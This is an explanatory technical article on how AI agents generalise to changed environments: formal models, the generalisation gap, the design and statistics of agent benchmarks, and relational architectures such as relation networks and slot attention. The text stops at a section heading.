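# Out-of-distribution generalisation and control stability of AI agents in changing environments

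## What counts as a new situation for an agent

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of an AI agent to keep performing well in conditions that differ systematically from those of its training. The agent may be a program that plays video games, a robot, or a language model that books flights through a browser. Developers can rarely train an agent in every condition it will meet. A robot may move from a simulator to a real floor, a motor may wear, or the buttons on a website may be moved. Control stability is a related property, the ability of a system to stay near its target, or return to it, after a disturbance. Studying either one requires an exact description of what has changed, and much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward.

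*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games that has become the standard teaching case. A program builds each level from a number called the seed, which determines the layout, the artwork and the placement of objects and enemies. In the easy setting, the recommended protocol trains an agent on 200 levels for 25 million steps, then measures its score on the full range of levels, which is nearly unlimited. (The hard setting uses 500 levels and 200 million steps.) The agent gets no further training on the new levels, so the test measures zero-shot generalisation.

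Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels before they performed as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. In a further experiment, agents played the levels in one fixed order and became competent at the first several. When the experimenters randomised the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

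The 200-level protocol is still in use, with small differences in the test set. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests on all easy levels, including those used in training, while *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) excludes the training levels by starting its test set at level 200. Only the second test set consists entirely of held-out environments, meaning environments that the experimenters kept out of training for use in testing. The overlap in the first should hardly affect scores, because there are so many levels to draw from.

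### Writing the change down

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses actions in it. The environment consists of its states, the rules by which they change, the actions it permits, and the observations and rewards it gives the agent. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. A Procgen agent, for example, observes a 64 by 64 pixel colour image, picks one of 15 actions and receives any reward the game gives.

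The usual formal model of an environment is the Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, R, T, p). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for a step from state s to state s′ by action a, T(s′|s, a) is the probability of that step, and p(s₀) is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, or sum of rewards. If the agent sees only part of the state, the model also includes an observation function, and the policy can use past observations to fill in information missing from the current one.

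A single Markov decision process describes one level, but generalisation needs a family of them. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak et al., 2015) defines this family as a function that assigns each context c its own Markov decision process M(c). The context is whatever distinguishes one member of the family from another, such as a level seed, a friction coefficient or a goal. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang et al., 2021) added different distributions over contexts for training and testing. In Procgen, the training distribution is uniform over 200 seeds and the test distribution is uniform over all seeds.

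Their example of a self-driving car shows that context can affect several parts of a task. A new town changes the starting states, weather and lighting change the observations, a different road surface changes the transitions, and a new destination changes the reward. "The car is somewhere new" could mean any of these changes, and a policy that handles fog well may still let the car skid on gravel.

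Two restrictions in this model matter for today's agents. First, the context must stay constant within an episode, which suits a game level but not a gripper that wears out halfway through a job. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) covers contexts that change during the episode, either by their own random process or under the influence of the agent's states and actions. Second, the model assumes the same set of actions in every context. But *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) lists action interfaces, dynamics and observations among the rules that shift for language-model agents, and asserts that performance often collapses when they do. One fix is to count every string of text as an available action, so that renaming a tool changes only what the strings do and not the set of actions.

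### Unseen levels and different distributions

A distribution shift occurs when the contexts or inputs an agent meets in use come from a different distribution than those in training, as when a policy trained in a simulator has to control a real robot. A test on unseen levels does not necessarily involve such a shift. Procgen's training levels are a random sample from the same distribution as its test levels, so nearly every test level is new to the agent, but none is out of distribution. A good test score is evidence that the agent learned the game rather than 200 particular levels, but not that it could cope if the game's physics changed.

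Kirk and colleagues also point out that a seed determines everything about a level at once. An experimenter who can only change the seed cannot make the enemies faster while keeping the walls the same. Studying a particular kind of change requires an environment whose factors can be set separately.

Block-stacking tasks can vary in the number, colour and shape of the blocks. Suppose a robot arm trains on towers of two, three, five and six blocks, built from red cubes and blue bricks.

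- A tower of four asks for interpolation, because four lies between heights the arm has practised.
- A tower of nine asks for extrapolation, because nine lies beyond them all.
- A tower of red bricks asks for a new combination of familiar factors: the arm has handled red things and bricks, never a red brick.

Kirk and colleagues give a numerical example. During training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 is a new combination, and friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5 is extrapolation. They also describe new combinations as points inside the convex hull of the training set, the smallest region without dents that contains it. Their own example falls outside that hull, because friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5 everywhere inside it and only 1 in the example. Checking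 the range of each factor separately gives the classification they intend. They see no reason to expect an ordinary policy to behave correctly at values entirely outside its experience. Where extrapolation succeeds, it must rely on something beyond standard training, such as prior knowledge, built-in assumptions about the variation, or adjustment during deployment.

Supervised learning has an older classification, which sorts shifts by the part of the joint distribution of inputs X and correct answers Y that changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives it compactly:

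- Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, while P(Y|X), the relation of answer to input, stays as it was.
- Label shift is a change in P(Y), how common each answer is, while P(X|Y), the look of the inputs that belong to each answer, stays as it was.
- Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) while the inputs keep their distribution.

*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) uses the example of a traffic-light controller, which shows how two of these types of shift apply to agents. The controller's network reads the number of vehicles in each lane. Covariate shift occurs if traffic grows and the lanes fill in unfamiliar proportions. If a familiar count now leads to quite different traffic over the next few minutes, that is concept shift, and the old response may be wrong even though the reading looks normal.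 The two are harder to tell apart for agents than for classifiers, because an agent's actions help determine its next inputs. A slippery floor first changes a robot's dynamics, and a moment later the robot is in poses that never occurred in training.

### The generalisation gap

The usual summary of a generalisation test is the difference between two scores. For a policy π,

GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test),

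where R is the expected return averaged over the contexts in each set. An agent that completes 0.90 of its training levels and 0.60 of the held-out levels has a gap of 0.30. An agent that plays at chance on both has a gap of zero and is useless, so the gap has to stand beside absolute performance. Cobbe and colleagues had already noticed that some Procgen gaps were small only because both scores were poor.

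Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured chance performance by having a policy that picks actions at random play the same levels. The game Heist gives a reward of 10 for completing a level and nothing otherwise.

| Heist, after 25 million steps | Training levels | Held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agents | 6.94 | 3.00 |
| Random play | 3.54 | 3.15 |

A comparison with random play shows that the agents learned a good deal about their 200 training levels but nothing measurable that carried over to other levels. The gap of 3.94 alone could be mistaken for partial transfer.

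In the game Miner, the gap is misleading in the opposite direction. Keshari ran the same trained networks in two ways after 8 million steps. When they drew each action at random according to the policy's probabilities, they averaged 5.93 on held-out levels, about five times the 1.17 of random play. When they always took the most probable action, they averaged 0.60. The gap was 1.55 with the first method and 0.61 with the second, so ranking the two by gap alone would favour the one that scored below random play.

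These runs come from one independent researcher, who used small training budgets and few repetitions, so the exact values would probably change in a larger study. The Heist result, at least, does not look specific to that set-up, because Cobbe and colleagues' own held-out curve for the game ends near 2, by Keshari's reading of their graph.

The gap between training and test scores can still be worth reporting. Results in reinforcement learning vary a great deal with the task and the tuning, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that someone deploying an agent in an unfamiliar setting may prefer a method with a somewhat lower test score and a smaller gap, since its performance is less likely to differ from its training results. This reasoning holds only if both scores are well above chance and the test levels are about as difficult as the training levels, because an easier test set shrinks the gap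 without any gain in skill. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging by test performance on a specified problem and using the gap as a supplement.

### Why the expected change needs a name

The insistence on a specified problem comes from an argument about what any method can achieve. Consider a robot that learns to put heavy blocks on the left and light ones on the right, in a workshop where every heavy block is red and every light one blue. Sorting by weight and sorting by colour both earn full reward. Repaint the blocks and only the weight rule survives. Break the weight sensor, leave the paint alone, and only the colour rule does. Nothing in the training data favours either rule, and a method that pushes the robot towards one of them improves generalisation under one change by spoiling it under the other. (If the owner wanted sorting by weight, colour is a proxy goal: a goal that coincided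 with the intended one in training and can come apart from it elsewhere.)

Kirk and colleagues put the point in general terms by analogy with David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorem, which states that any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A sharpened version of the theorem shows the limits of the analogy. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that the equality holds over a finite set of equally likely problems only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling which solution earns which score in any of its problems always gives a problem that is also in the set. Problem classes of practical interest are unlikely to have that property. Friction, for example, does not vary in every conceivable way. The theorem therefore does not rule out a method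 that does better on all the changes an engineer will really face.

Any advantage one method has over another comes from a match between what it assumes and what really changes, so "this agent generalises better" has no definite meaning until the speaker names the changes. In *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that researchers across their field used the term loosely. One group claimed generalisability for handling objects in various indoor scenes, another for similar tasks indoors and outdoors, and a third for web tasks that ranged from travel to shopping. They propose that authors state where their claim falls in a shared hierarchy, such as web, then travel, then ticket booking.

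### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in several steps through tools, text commands or a computer screen. For example, it can open an airline's site, fill in the forms and pay for a flight, while a language model alone can explain how to book one.

The harness is the software that makes this possible. It supplies the model with observations, memory and tools, and carries out the model's actions. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves "harness" for the loop that runs the model and "scaffolding" for its prompts and tool descriptions, but acknowledges that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. Under either definition, the policy no longer depends on the network alone, because the same weights can behave very differently with a different prompt or memory. Anthropic's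 *Demystifying evals for AI agents* concludes that a test of an agent is always a test of the harness and model together. To measure the effect of a new website, a tester therefore has to keep the harness the same.

Developers train such models for agent work in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further to imitate demonstrations, such as recordings of successful bookings. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the task itself, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the choices that led to reward.

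Zhang and colleagues define generalisability relative to the fine-tuning data. For example, an agent fine-tuned only on the website of the airline Delta should also be able to use the site of the budget carrier Frontier, which has different prices, seat maps and payment steps. This definition is workable because developers know what data they used for fine-tuning. But Frontier's site may not be new to the underlying model, which may have been trained on its pages, or on text about them, before fine-tuning. A Procgen agent that starts from random weights has had no such earlier exposure.

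A language-model agent can also adapt during the test, which means changing its behaviour in response to what it observes in the new environment, whether or not its weights change. Kirk and colleagues define zero-shot evaluation so that it rules out training on the test environments but allows a policy with memory to adjust within a single episode. An agent that reads an error message, corrects a parameter name and tries again has therefore adapted, but its result still counts as zero-shot.

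### Staying on target and acting alike

An agent can succeed in a new environment and still behave unsteadily there. For a physical system, the relevant property is control stability. A drone is stable against a gust if it settles back at its set height after being pushed aside, rather than swinging wider with each correction. Engineers can sometimes prove stability from a mathematical model of the machine.

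An agent is behaviourally consistent if it acts alike on repeated, reworded, lengthened or interrupted versions of the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure part of this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of the runs, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the average over tasks is the agent's outcome consistency. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds, 0.25 if it succeeds three times in four, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A task the agent always fails also scores 1, because the measure is designed to exclude competence.

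They treat changes of wording separately, under robustness, which they measure as accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Small inconsistencies compound when every attempt has to work. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75 per cent chance of success on each try succeeds three times in a row only about 42 per cent of the time.

A drone that returns to its hover after every gust is stable, even if it takes a different route each time. A badly tuned drone may be consistent but unstable, tipping over in exactly the same way each time. Stability in the engineer's sense is harder to define for a booking agent, because there is no agreed measure of how far a half-finished reservation is from its target.

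## Designing a test for a given kind of change

Suppose a company has fine-tuned an agent to book flights on five airlines' websites. It wants to know whether the agent will cope when those sites change, or when customers ask for a sixth airline. A test takes seven steps:

1. List what may change in use. An airline may move its buttons, rename a menu, add a payment step or price in another currency.
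2. Choose the factors to vary, such as the page layout and the payment steps.
3. Decide what stays fixed, including the harness, the trips to book and the number of actions the agent may take.
4. Keep whole groups out of training, such as an entire airline, and not only a few trips on airlines the agent already knows.
5. Set a baseline, such as the success rate of a simple script or of people who have never used the site.
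6. Fix the number of runs before looking at any results.
7. Report the result for each factor separately.

Testing two factors requires four versions of the site: the original, one with the new layout, one with the new payment steps and one with both. The fourth is needed because changes can interact. If the agent completes 90 per cent of bookings on the original site and 80 per cent with either change alone, one might expect about 70 per cent with both. A result of 40 per cent would mean that the changes together do far more damage than their separate effects suggest. Each added factor doubles the number of versions, so six factors would need 64, and most tests have to be limited to a few factors.

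### Random levels and controlled factors

A program can generate test environments at random, as in Procgen, or an experimenter can set each factor by hand. Random generation produces too many levels for an agent to pass by memorising them. But an experimenter cannot vary one factor alone by changing the random seed, so Kirk and colleagues argue that a purely random design limits the precision of research. The Distracting Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks, has separate parameters for factors such as object colours and camera angle, so an experimenter can move the camera without changing anything else. However, there may be too few hand-set scenes to rule out memorisation.

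Kirk and colleagues recommend combining random generation with controlled variation. In a driving simulator, for example, an experimenter could generate 200 random routes and run the agent on them with dry roads, then again with wet roads. The number of routes guards against memorisation, and only the road surface differs between the two sets of runs.

Even a very large random generator leaves gaps, and a change that it cannot make can only be tested with tasks written by hand. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents trained in XLand, a vast family of generated worlds and games. The researchers also hand-wrote tasks that their generator would produce extremely rarely or never. Some of these tasks used worlds without ramps, some included unfamiliar co-players, and some had the experimenters intervene halfway through an episode.

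### Keeping the rest fixed

For a language-model agent, the harness is the easiest thing to change by accident. *WebPageBench* (2026) runs web agents on 152 tasks, scored from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6-luna scored 0.796 with one harness and 0.592 with another, openmanus, while Gemini-3.8-flash had its best result, 0.822, with openmanus. A tester who switched harness between the old website and the new one could therefore see a drop of about 0.2 that the website did not cause. The tester could not correct for this by knowing which harness is better, because that depends on the model.

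Smaller details of the set-up matter too. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, some experimenters give the agent a list of valid actions at each step, such as opening a particular cabinet. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, supplied only general templates for actions, because a list of valid moves gives away part of the solution. They also used ScienceWorld, a text game with elementary-school science tasks, and found that some tasks could not be solved in 50 steps. They therefore gave each kind of task a limit between 50 and 150 steps, based on how many a rule-based program needed. With a single short limit, an agent could fail a new task only because it ran out of steps.

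### Holding out whole groups

ALFWorld has six types of task and ScienceWorld has ten topics. The tasks in their official test sets are new to the agent but belong to the same types and topics as those in training. For example, an agent trained to heat one object and put it away may be tested on heating another. ALFWorld's official "unseen" set also leaves almost no room to distinguish good agents from better ones. Ferraz and colleagues found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning was enough for the model Qwen 2.5-7B to score 94.1 per cent on it, above the 89.6 per cent of a rule-based expert program.

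They rebuilt both tests by dividing the task types into an easy and a hard group, and fine-tuned only on the easy one. In ALFWorld, the easy tasks are placing an object, cleaning and placing an object, and examining an object under a lamp. The hard tasks are cooling and placing an object, heating and placing an object, and placing two objects. In ScienceWorld, the easy group has 17 tasks, including boiling, melting and finding animals, and the hard group has 13, including genetics, growing plants and testing conductivity. The table gives success rates in per cent after fine-tuning on the easy groups.

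| Model | ALFWorld, easy | ALFWorld, hard | ScienceWorld, easy | ScienceWorld, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 98.6 | 34.4 | 38.8 | 15.6 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 61.6 | 1.6 | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 86.3 | 21.3 | 24.7 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 98.6 | 23.0 | 43.5 | 14.1 |

The hard tasks are both new to the agent and harder, so either could have caused the drop. The official ALFWorld test set has 134 tasks, 61 of them hard. The Qwen 2.5-7B agent with the official training scored 94.1 per cent, which means it failed about eight tasks. Even if all of those were hard tasks, it solved about 87 per cent of the hard ones. The agent that had never trained on those task types solved 21.3 per cent, so most of the drop must come from unfamiliarity.

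The ScienceWorld result is less clear. Before any fine-tuning, Ministral already scored 14.4 per cent on the easy tasks and 5.1 per cent on the hard ones. Fine-tuning on easy tasks roughly tripled both figures, so the final gap largely reflects a difference that already existed. The cleanest design would be to train a second agent on both groups and compare the two agents on the hard tasks alone.

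The choice of group also sets the scope of the claim. Success on an unfamiliar airline supports a claim about airlines but is weak evidence about hotel bookings.

### Test material in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test material in an agent's training data. Language models train on large amounts of public text, so once someone publishes a benchmark's tasks, solutions or source code, the training data of later models may include them. For example, Ferraz and colleagues excluded heating tasks from fine-tuning, but ALFWorld has been public since 2021, so the underlying models may already have been trained on its tasks.

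Contamination can distort a test of generalisation in either direction. If the held-out tasks have leaked into the training data, the agent appears to generalise better than it does. If only the original tasks have leaked and the altered versions are new, memorisation inflates only the score on the originals, and the agent's skill appears more fragile than it is.

Test designers usually guard against contamination by keeping some of the test private. OpenAI's *GeneBench Pro* has 129 problems. Ten are public, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis holds 50 for independent tests, and OpenAI keeps the other 69. Outsiders can see what the problems look like, and a third party can test models on unpublished ones. Comparing public and private scores can also expose contamination, although ten public problems are too few for a reliable comparison.

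Keeping test problems secret makes errors harder to find, because fewer people can check the problems. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems, which led the developers to change prompts and data and to redesign problems whose answers were not sufficiently determined. Randomly generated tests are less exposed to leaks. Publishing the generator reveals what kind of levels to expect, but the tester can still generate new ones on the day of the test.

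### Human baselines

A low score may mean that the agent generalises badly or that the tasks are impossible, and testing people on the same tasks helps to show which. *Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces GauntletBench, which uses five web applications that other benchmarks seldom cover: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. Each application has 20 tasks that rely heavily on vision, with a focus on perceiving change over time, understanding graphics and reasoning in three dimensions. The best agent succeeded on 19.1 per cent of the tasks, while people without expert knowledge succeeded on over 80 per cent, so the tasks are feasible.

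The gap is far too large to be due to chance in sampling, but its cause is uncertain. All 100 tasks combine an unusual application with heavy demands on vision, and there is no matching set of equally visual tasks in familiar software. An agent could therefore fail because the circuit designer is new to it or because it reads diagrams badly in any software. Each application has only 20 tasks, so one task changes its score by five percentage points and comparisons between applications are rough. The figures date from June 2026, and newer agents may do better. The results are broadly consistent with *Workflow-GYM*, where the strongest models completed only around 30 per cent of 300 long tasks in more than 50 specialist programs.

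"Human performance" can mean very different things. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each problem. Because some participants made little effort, it used the 80th-percentile score on each problem as the human baseline. On a problem marked pass or fail, five passes in 20 attempts would be enough for the baseline to count as a pass. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) had 21 to 30 college students play each game. It compared agents with the best one, three and five records, and reported the average over all participants in an appendix. An agent that scores below the best student may still beat most of the others.

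### How many runs are enough

An agent that succeeds in 40 of 50 runs has an observed success rate of 80 per cent, but its true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range. Its method of calculation would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. For an observed rate p in n independent runs, the Wilson interval, a standard choice, is

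[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If an agent succeeds in 40 of 50 runs on the original site, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is about 67 to 89 per cent. If it then succeeds in 35 of 50 runs on the altered site, its success rate has dropped by ten percentage points. The approximate 95 per cent interval for that change extends from a gain of 7 points to a loss of 27, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a serious one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true fall from 80 to 70 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the tester needs roughly 290 runs on each version.

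Running the same tasks on both versions often reduces the number of tasks needed, because task difficulty is then the same for both. McNemar's test uses only the tasks whose outcome changed. If five of 50 tasks change from pass to fail and none change from fail to pass, the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25 per cent, which is above the 5 per cent threshold. If seven tasks change to fail and two change to pass, the net drop is also ten percentage points, but the probability is about 18 per cent.

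Ferraz and colleagues applied this test to their own results. Giving the fine-tuned Ministral agent examples of past attempts raised its success rate on the 64 hard ScienceWorld tasks from 15.6 to 28.1 per cent, but this gain of eight tasks did not reach the 5 per cent threshold. In separate experiments, they ran each configuration with three random seeds. The model always chose its most probable output, but the seed still changed things such as object placement. In one ALFWorld configuration, the standard deviation across seeds was 6.2 points.

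Some recent results come from far fewer runs. *The Trinity* (2026), which tests a method for improving an agent's harness, reports that success on the TextQuests text games rose from 0 to 22.2 per cent. The test had nine episodes, so the improvement is two successes. If the old and new harnesses were equally good, both successes would occur with the new one by chance about 24 per cent of the time.

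Its result for solving Rubik's cubes is much stronger statistically, a rise from 13.3 to 80 per cent over 45 episodes. But the 45 episodes used only three starting scrambles. They are good evidence of improvement on those scrambles and weak evidence about others. Repeated runs in one environment tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information about new environments than the same number of runs in different ones. A common approximation for the effective number of runs is

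n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per environment and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same environment. Fifty runs spread over ten websites, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 17 independent ones. The interval around 80 per cent then widens to roughly 56 to 93. A tester who wants to know about new websites should therefore spend the budget on more websites. Repeats are useful for the separate question of whether the agent behaves consistently.

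### Reporting factors separately

WebPageBench includes altered versions of some of its web tasks, which could show how much a change of interface lowers an agent's success rate. But each submission receives one main score over all 152 tasks, with no separate figures for originals and variants. In a test with equal numbers of each, an agent that completes 90 per cent of the originals and 50 per cent of the variants would score 70 per cent overall. An agent that completes 70 per cent of both would get the same score, although only the first agent does worse on the variants.

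*Gaia2* (2026), a suite of 1,120 scenarios for language-model agents, divides its results by capability. Five core groups, with 800 scenarios in total, cover execution, search, ambiguity, adaptability and time. These groups overlap. A timing task often requires searching too, so a low timing score may reflect poor searching. The developers tried scenarios that deliberately combined three or more capabilities, but found them unnatural and hard to score clearly, so they let such combinations arise within ordinary tasks.

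Dividing tasks by capability shows which kinds of task an agent finds difficult. To show how a change in the environment affects the agent, the tester has to make that change and keep the task the same. One of Gaia2's two additional splits comes closer to this by replacing apps with other agents. The main agent can no longer use those apps' tools directly and has to send messages to the other agents to get the work done.

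Reporting each factor separately also makes false alarms more likely. If a tester checks eight factors that have no real effect, each at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34 per cent when the checks are independent. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of factors, which here gives 0.625 per cent. The stricter threshold again raises the number of runs required, which is another reason to choose few factors at the start.

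### Does success show understanding?

An agent can complete a task without learning much about its surroundings, and may then struggle when something moves. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, tried to measure this knowledge directly. In their method, Task2Quiz, an agent carries out tasks in a text-based world and then takes a quiz about it. The benchmark has 30 environments, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions.

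The environments have 3 to 20 rooms, with locked doors and containers and some useless keys. A program selects tasks that together take the agent through as many of the reachable rooms and objects as possible. The questions then cover where things are, which rooms connect and in which direction, which key fits which lock, and whether something is open or locked. Another program works out the correct answers from the game's data and the agent's history. For example, if the agent never reached the kitchen, the correct response to a question about an apple there is that the question cannot be answered.

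| Model | Tasks completed, % | Quiz answers correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.75 | 50.23 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.84 | 54.25 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.16 | 52.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.38 | 58.55 |

The model that completed the fewest tasks did best on the quiz, so Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to understanding. Agents did worst on properties they could discover only by trying an object, such as whether a box is locked. GPT-5.1 answered 62.5 per cent of location questions correctly but 35.9 per cent of property questions. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of exploration, since developers usually optimise agents to finish a task in few steps.

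The scoring rule may also explain Qwen's lead. The quiz score divides correct answers by all questions, including those that the agent's history made unanswerable. An agent that sees little of the world faces more of these, and can score well by recognising that it does not know the answers. Since each agent has its own answer key, the quiz scores are not strictly comparable. Scoring answerable and unanswerable questions separately would show how much this matters.

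The test covers four models from 2025 in fairly simple text worlds and ends with the quiz, so it does not show whether agents with better quiz scores generalise better. An experimenter could check this by moving the keys or blocking a door after the quiz, setting new tasks, and seeing whether the agents that knew the old layout best adjusted most successfully.

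## Testing reasoning about relations between objects

Many changes replace the objects in an environment but leave the relations between them intact. A cup can still stand left of a plate when both come from a new set, and a key still opens its lock after someone repaints the door. An agent can carry on as before if it has learned the relation, but not if it has only stored how the familiar objects look, because the new ones won't match.

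Suppose an agent trains in rooms with one coloured key and two locked boxes, and the key always opens the box of its own colour. The training colours are red, blue and green. One policy that earns full reward has a separate rule for each colour, such as taking the red key to the red box. Another policy compares the key's colour with each box's colour and chooses the match. The two policies behave identically in every training room.

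In the test, the key is orange and the boxes are orange and red. The table has no entry for orange. A neural network that has learned the equivalent of the table will still choose a box, and it may well choose the red one, because orange resembles red more than it resembles blue or green. The comparing policy chooses the orange box, although it never trained on orange. If each colour is a list of red, green and blue intensities, red is (1, 0, 0) and orange is (1, 0.5, 0), so the orange key is at distance 0 from the orange box and 0.5 from the red one.

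A fair test changes the objects but keeps the relation between them. If orange keys opened purple boxes in the new rooms, the relation would have changed, and a policy that compares colours would fail every time. The tester also has to remove other cues. If the correct box were always the nearer one, an agent could succeed without comparing colours.

### Comparing every pair

Training alone may produce either policy, so researchers have tried to build the comparison into the network. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, did this with the relation network. Its input is a set O of n objects, each of them a list of numbers such as colour and position. Its output is

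RN(O) = f( Σᵢ,ⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ) ).

Here g is a small neural network that takes two objects and produces a list of numbers representing how they are related. The relation network applies the same g to every ordered pair and adds up the results. A second network, f, turns the total into an answer. Because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, the order of the objects in the input does not affect the answer.

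An ordinary network that receives all the objects at once would have to learn the comparison separately for each pair of input positions. The relation network learns it once but computes it for all n² pairs of objects, so 10 objects need 100 evaluations of g and 20 need 400.

Sharing g does not guarantee that it learns to compare objects. It is an ordinary neural network, so it could memorise that red goes with red and blue with blue, and then fail on a colour it was not trained on, such as orange.

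### Attention between objects

Self-attention also considers every pair, but it lets the network decide how much each object should contribute to the description of another. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) used it in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* to train an agent that acts, where the relation network had mostly answered questions. It works in four steps:

1. The network computes three vectors from each object's description, called the query, the key and the value. (This "key" has nothing to do with keys that open boxes.)
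2. For objects i and j, it takes the dot product of i's query and j's key and divides by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. A high score means that j matters to i.
3. A softmax function turns i's scores into positive weights that sum to one.
4. The network adds up all the values, multiplied by these weights, and uses the result to update i's description.

With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the weighted sums for all objects are softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. The number of comparisons again grows as n². Repeating the steps lets the network follow chains of relations. After one round, the description of a physical key can include the box it opens, and after a second round it can include what that box leads to.

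Zambaldi and colleagues tested the agent in Box-World, a room of 12 by 12 pixels with scattered keys and locked boxes. A key opens a lock of its own colour and then disappears. Most boxes contain another key, and one contains a gem. Only one sequence of boxes leads to the gem, and opening a wrong box ends the level. In training levels, the agent had to open between one and four boxes to reach the gem. The relational agent solved over 98 per cent of these levels, while a control agent with extra convolutional layers in place of attention solved under 75 per cent.

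Both agents then took two harder tests without further training. On levels that needed six, eight or ten boxes, the relational agent solved over 88 per cent. The control agent solved 5 per cent with six boxes and none with eight or ten. On levels requiring a key and lock combination that had never been on the path to the gem in training, the relational agent solved 97 per cent and the control agent 13 per cent.

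The second test is less demanding than the orange key case. All the colours were familiar, and the combinations had appeared in training, on paths that led to dead ends. Training had penalised opening those boxes, so the control agent may have failed partly because it had learned to avoid them. The result shows that the relational agent could use familiar colours in a new role, but not how it would handle a colour it had never seen.

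The benefit was also less clear in a more complex game. The same researchers trained agents to collect minerals in StarCraft II with two soldiers, then tested them with five. The best relational agent generalised better than the control agent, but results varied widely between training runs and the advantage shrank in larger networks.

### Finding the objects

Both mechanisms need a set of objects, but a camera supplies only pixels. Santoro's and Zambaldi's groups avoided the problem by treating each cell of a coarse grid over the image as an object. This suits Box-World, where a key is a single pixel. In a photograph, a mug covers many cells, and one cell may contain parts of both the mug and the table. The grid also requires a lot of computation. Santoro and colleagues reduced each image to roughly 8 by 8 cells, which makes 64 "objects" and 4,096 pairs.

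Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, described a way to group cells into objects first. The network starts with a fixed number of slots, which are vectors drawn at random from one shared distribution. It then divides each cell's attention among the slots in shares that sum to one, so one slot's share can grow only if others shrink. A small recurrent network updates each slot using an average of the cells, weighted by that slot's shares. After three rounds, each slot usually represents one object, and seven slots form only 49 pairs.

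The model learns without object labels by decoding each slot into a partial image with a mask, combining the parts, and comparing the result with the original. On CLEVR6, a set of computer-generated scenes with at most six objects, the masks scored 98.8 for agreement with the true outlines, on an index that excludes the background and runs from 0 for random grouping to 100 for a perfect match. Because all the slots start from the same distribution, the user can add more at test time. With 11 slots instead of seven, segmentation remained strong on scenes with up to ten objects.

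These scenes have plain backgrounds, and Locatello and colleagues expected difficulty with complicated backgrounds and textures. Later methods changed what the network reconstructs. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes several, including DINOSAUR, which reconstructs the features of a pretrained vision network instead of the pixels. But Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* that existing slot methods are still too sensitive to low-level features and capture only limited information about shapes and contours. An error at this stage affects every later one. For example, if one slot contains both the key and the box, later stages cannot compare the two.

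### CLEVR and the matrix puzzles

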